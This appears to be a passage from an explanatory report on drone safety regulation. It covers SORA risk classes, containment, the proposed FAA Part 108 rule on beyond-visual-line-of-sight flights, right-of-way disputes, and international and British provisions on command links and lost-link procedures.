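A fleet of 100 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would log 100,000 hours annually. Even 3,000 hours of testing without a failure can't rule out about two crashes a week in such a fleet. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the drones fly over.

Flight hours also test some functions much more than others. The 3,000 hours test stabilisation continuously. If the drone meets another aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, as assumed earlier, they test the avoidance function only about three times. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per encounter, so a learned avoidance function could pass the whole programme and still fail in most encounters.

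Natural link losses would also be too rare to test the fail-safe well, so the criteria require manufacturers to cause failures on purpose. The tests must show that a probable failure of the propulsion, the command link, GPS or the control station doesn't cause a loss of control or make the drone leave its area. After losing the link, the drone must automatically and immediately carry out a predetermined action, which can be flight, loiter, landing or termination. The manufacturer chooses the action and must state it in the flight manual, along with the minimum link performance the pilot needs to control the aircraft reliably.

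### Ground risk and air risk in SORA

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) begins by assessing the flight instead of the aircraft. An operator works out how much harm a crash could do, which determines how much evidence the authority will ask for. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, developed the method, and version 2.5 is the basis for current European and British practice.

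The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on the densest population under the route. Each tenfold increase in density raises the class by one. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute, or by showing that most people below will be under a roof. The air risk class runs from a, where there is almost no other traffic, to d, around busy airports. Together, the two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from 1 to 6. Each step up is meant to represent a tenfold lower rate of loss of control, from one in 10 flight hours at SAIL 1 to one in a million at SAIL 6.

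Suppose a delivery drone is 2 metres across, weighs less than 25 kg and has a top speed of 25 m/s. It flies at 90 metres in uncontrolled airspace, either to a town or over farmland to a village.

| Step | Farmland and village | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Densest area under the route | 400 people per km² | 3,000 people per km² |
| Ground risk class before mitigation | 5 | 6 |
| After credit for roofs (−1) and a parachute (−1) | 3 | 4 |
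| Air risk class | b | c |
| SAIL | 2 | 4 |
| Intended limit on loss of control | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Failure-free hours needed to show this at 95% confidence | 300 | 30,000 |

Without the roofs and the parachute, the village flight would also be SAIL 4. The two measures make a drone acceptable that loses control a hundred times as often. A simple estimate shows why:

deaths per flight hour = rate of loss of control × people per square metre × area the crash makes lethal × share of people not protected

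SORA's tables are built around a target of about one death per million flight hours. If a drone has a lethal area of 20 square metres (an illustrative figure) and no parachute, a crash in an area with 400 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, would kill 0.008 people on average. At one crash per 10,000 flight hours, that is 0.8 deaths per million flight hours. If roofs and a parachute each cut deaths by 90%, the drone could crash once every 100 hours with the same death rate.

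The safety case therefore depends heavily on the parachute, which reduces the risk only if it works when the drone fails. If half of the failures also stopped the parachute from opening, the estimate would rise from 0.8 to 4.4 deaths per million hours. An operator who uses a parachute to avoid verifying a neural network still has to show that the parachute and the network don't share a power supply or a processor.

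The air risk part of SORA requires less of the drone than one might expect. In class b, the operator's method of detecting traffic should find about half of the aircraft nearby, and in class c about 90%. Over farmland, a receiver for position broadcasts might find half of the traffic without a camera, but it would miss the light aircraft in the invented encounter, which broadcasts nothing. SORA allows this because encounters are rare there, but meeting the requirement doesn't show that the drone would avoid that aircraft.

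### Containment

The calculation for the village holds only if a failed drone can't fly to the town. SORA deals with this through containment. The operator defines the volume in which the drone will fly, including the space it needs for abnormal manoeuvres, and surrounds that volume with a ground risk buffer where a falling drone may land. Beyond the buffer is the adjacent area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 km and at most 35 km. The delivery drone could cover 4.5 km in that time, so the operator has to assess the minimum of 5 km.

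A common starting point is to make the buffer as wide as the flight is high. At 90 metres, the buffer is just wide enough for the drone in the earlier example, which travelled 86 metres after losing power. Under a parachute in an 8 m/s wind, the same drone would drift 144 metres, so using a parachute to lower the ground risk class also requires a wider buffer.

How reliable the containment must be depends on the size of the drone, who is in the adjacent area and the SAIL of the flight. At the stricter levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and software whose errors could do so must follow a recognised development standard. Only a small part of the system needs this verification. The learned controller can remain unverified if a simple, independent device ends the flight at the boundary, as in run-time assurance. The Airspeeder that climbed to 8,000 feet had such a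 device, but its team had never tested the device's radio range.

The drone also has to stay inside the assessed volume after it loses its link. Suppose the operator routes it around the town, 4 km east and then 3 km north. If the link drops at the far end and the drone flies straight home, it takes the 5 km diagonal across the town, and the assessment for 400 people per square kilometre no longer applies. Retracing the outward route is 2 km longer and uses more battery, but it keeps the drone over the ground the operator assessed.

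### Part 108 and the manufacturer's declaration

In the United States, companies have needed individual waivers and exemptions to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). Congress gave the agency 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, and Ryan reported that it was still there on 3 December. The final text was not public when the review began, so the provisions below are those of the proposal.

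Under Part 108, the manufacturer would declare that its drone meets consensus standards instead of getting a type certificate from the FAA, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains. The drone industry association AUVSI supports this, and its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* argues that the patchwork of waivers has kept companies from expanding. In *The Fine Print of Part 108*, Ernst sees a conflict of interest, because the company that declares a drone compliant also profits from selling it.

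The objection is stronger for larger drones. The proposal covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds at speeds of up to 87 knots. A drone at both limits would carry about 600,000 joules of kinetic energy, 24 times the energy with which the Airspeeder hit the ground. A declaration is also only as good as the standard behind it. If the avoidance standard requires tests only against aircraft that broadcast their position, a manufacturer could honestly declare compliance for a network that had never detected a non-broadcasting aircraft.

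The proposal also limits the harm a crash could do. Drones would operate from access-controlled sites and fly at or below 400 feet. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes five categories of population density, with stricter conditions for denser areas, and a ban on flying over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

The operator would have a supervisor responsible for its flights and "flight coordinators" who watch over the aircraft. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained* compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command, but one coordinator could monitor several drones and would control them only through a simplified interface. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* notes that neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

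Many operators objected that nobody could take over by hand. According to DLA Piper (2025), they argued that coordinators who can only issue high-level commands are no longer a safety backstop, and that the rule would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. Manual control can help while the link works, since a person watching video might correct an error by the avoidance software. It matters less after the link drops, because no pilot could help then, and a drone built to fly without manual control is better prepared for that. Manual control has also caused accidents. The Predator pilot near Nogales shut off the engine because a lever was in the wrong position, and a coordinator's simple interface would not have included that lever.

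### Who has to avoid whom

The collision-avoidance provisions drew the most criticism. According to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B or "electronic conspicuity" equipment, a cheaper, portable alternative. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, states that drones would also have to give way in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C), near aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas. In all other cases, the drone would have priority.

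The equipment requirement is even narrower. Proposed sections 108.180(b) and 108.185(d)(5)(ii) would require drones to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast nothing, but only in Class B and C airspace and over the densest population category. In the invented encounter over farmland at 300 feet, the delivery drone would not need any way to detect the silent light aircraft. The aircraft's pilot would still have to give way to the drone, which the pilot may not see.

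More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed the right of way, and many raised practical concerns of this kind. VAI's *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry's association, demands that crewed aircraft always have priority and that the FAA define what detect-and-avoid equipment must be able to do. DroneUp, a drone operator that would benefit from the proposed priority for drones, also opposes it and wants every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast its position. According to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), the proposed traffic management service would separate drones only from each other, and drones would not broadcast ADS-B.

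The FAA had considered requiring broadcasts below 500 feet but dropped the idea because of the cost to aircraft owners. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked, among other things, whether suitable portable devices exist, how soon they could reach the market, and whether they can warn the pilot when they stop working. Some commenters opposed any new equipment for crewed aircraft and wanted the requirements to fall on drones instead. Others said that equipping drones to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast was too expensive and not proven to improve safety.

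Whether every aircraft must broadcast its position largely decides how much flight-critical work a learned function has to do. If all aircraft broadcast, a drone needs only a receiver and a written rule for turning away, and the neural network that recognises aircraft in camera images becomes a backup for broken transmitters. If some aircraft don't broadcast, the drone depends on that network to detect them. Requiring broadcasts would remove most of this problem, which is the hardest in the field, but people who get nothing from drone deliveries would have to pay for the radios.

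The accident record doesn't show how urgent the problem is. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Conspicuity White Paper* (2024) counts 12 confirmed or highly probable collisions between drones and crewed aircraft since 2017. None injured anyone, although some repairs cost more than $100,000. But US drones flew mainly within their pilots' sight in those years, so the count can't be used to predict the collision rate when thousands fly out of sight.

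GAO's 2026 report found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, according to Ryan. The FAA had reopened its comment period before that report appeared, which shows that the agency already regarded the question as unsettled.

### What Part 108 would require when the link drops

According to Pillsbury, operators would have to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* also describes coverage and lost-link handling as the operator's responsibility. The operator would therefore choose whether the aircraft holds, returns, diverts or lands.

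Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the proposal for requiring "adequate communications coverage" without a threshold, and suggests that the link should be available more than 99% of the time. This would be clearer, but a useful threshold would also limit how long a single gap may last. With 99% availability, the link can be down for 36 seconds in an hour of flight. A drone that waits 10 seconds before declaring its link lost would do so if those seconds came as one gap, but not if they came as 36 separate one-second gaps.

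Proposed section 108.185(d)(2) would bar command links on unlicensed frequencies in the denser population categories. Drone U's *Part 108*, from a company that trains drone pilots, objects to this restriction. Anyone may transmit on those frequencies, so a drone over a city would share them with many wireless networks. The FCC, the US communications regulator, had proposed in *Spectrum Rules and Policies for the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) to give drones licensed access to the band from 5030 to 5091 MHz for safety-critical links. Cellular networks are the other main candidate. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), the FCC has issued a waiver until October 2029 for nationwide tests of these networks in drone safety operations.

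According to the FAA's fact sheet, operators would report each drone's total flight hours, unplanned landings, and losses of control or communication, among other things. These data could be used to calculate the rate of link loss, which can't be calculated from accident files.

### International and British provisions on the link

ICAO's standards for the command link apply from 26 November 2026, mainly to larger remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. A small delivery drone that never leaves its own country normally comes under national rules instead.

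The US standards body RTCA has written three documents on drone radio links. DO-362A covers the performance of ground-based radio links in the band around 5 GHz, and the FAA uses it in its equipment standard for those radios. DO-377A covers the link as a whole system. A respondent to the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) describes the DO-377 standard as a method for working out the required link performance from an analysis of what could go wrong. DO-400 gives guidance on lost-link procedures that controllers and other pilots can predict, but none of the three documents specifies which field an operator should land in.

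The CAA is writing guidance on links for drones at SAIL 1 to 3. Its *C2 Link Policy Concept* (2026) summarises twelve detailed responses to its proposals, from telecoms companies, manufacturers, drone operators and others. Respondents mostly supported using existing standards but wanted lighter requirements for low-risk flights, and one said it would rather have no standard than the wrong one.

The CAA confirmed that it currently requires no assurance evidence at SAIL 1 and 2 for the SORA objective on link performance. The village delivery in the worked example is SAIL 2, so its operator would have to state that the link suits the flight but not prove it. At SAIL 3, the CAA will accept EASA's method of demonstrating compliance as one of several options. It also plans guidance on keeping logs of link performance, which would show afterwards whether the link met the flight's needs.

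The CAA is keeping an initial height limit of 120 metres for drones that use public 4G and 5G networks. Operators build these networks for people on the ground. A drone higher up may switch between cells more often, which adds delay, and may interfere with other users. Respondents called the limit arbitrary and noted that some city buildings are taller. The CAA replied that it already allows exceptions for work on tall structures, that it can judge private networks case by case, and that it may relax the limit as it gains experience.

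One respondent said that a drone company can't know how a 4G network will perform along a route until it has flown there, and that even the network operator may not know. The respondent concluded that no single link needs guaranteed performance as long as the whole system can cope, using several links and a safe response to losing them all. The CAA answered that network operators have some tools for predicting performance and can improve them with data from real flights.

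The respondent's conclusion is sound if the response to a lost link is safe. A drone that can finish its flight, avoid traffic and land without help relies much less on its radio link than one that can only hover until its battery runs low. But the evidence for this response is still missing from the guidance. Operators currently have more advice on keeping the link than on what to do without it, because the CAA is developing its lost-link policy separately and plans to consult on it later in 2026.

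| Provision | What it prescribes for the link or its loss | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FAA durability and reliability criteria | An automatic, predetermined response, shown by test | Which response |
| Part 108 (proposed) | Communications coverage and a lost-link procedure | How good the coverage must be, and which procedure |
| ICAO | When a link counts as lost, and how that state ends | The waiting time, which depends on the airspace |
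| DO-362A and DO-377A | Radio performance, and a method for setting link requirements | What the aircraft does without a link |
| DO-400 | Guidance on predictable procedures | The choice for a particular flight |
| CAA, SAIL 1 to 3 | Link requirements that rise with the risk | The lost-link policy, still in preparation |
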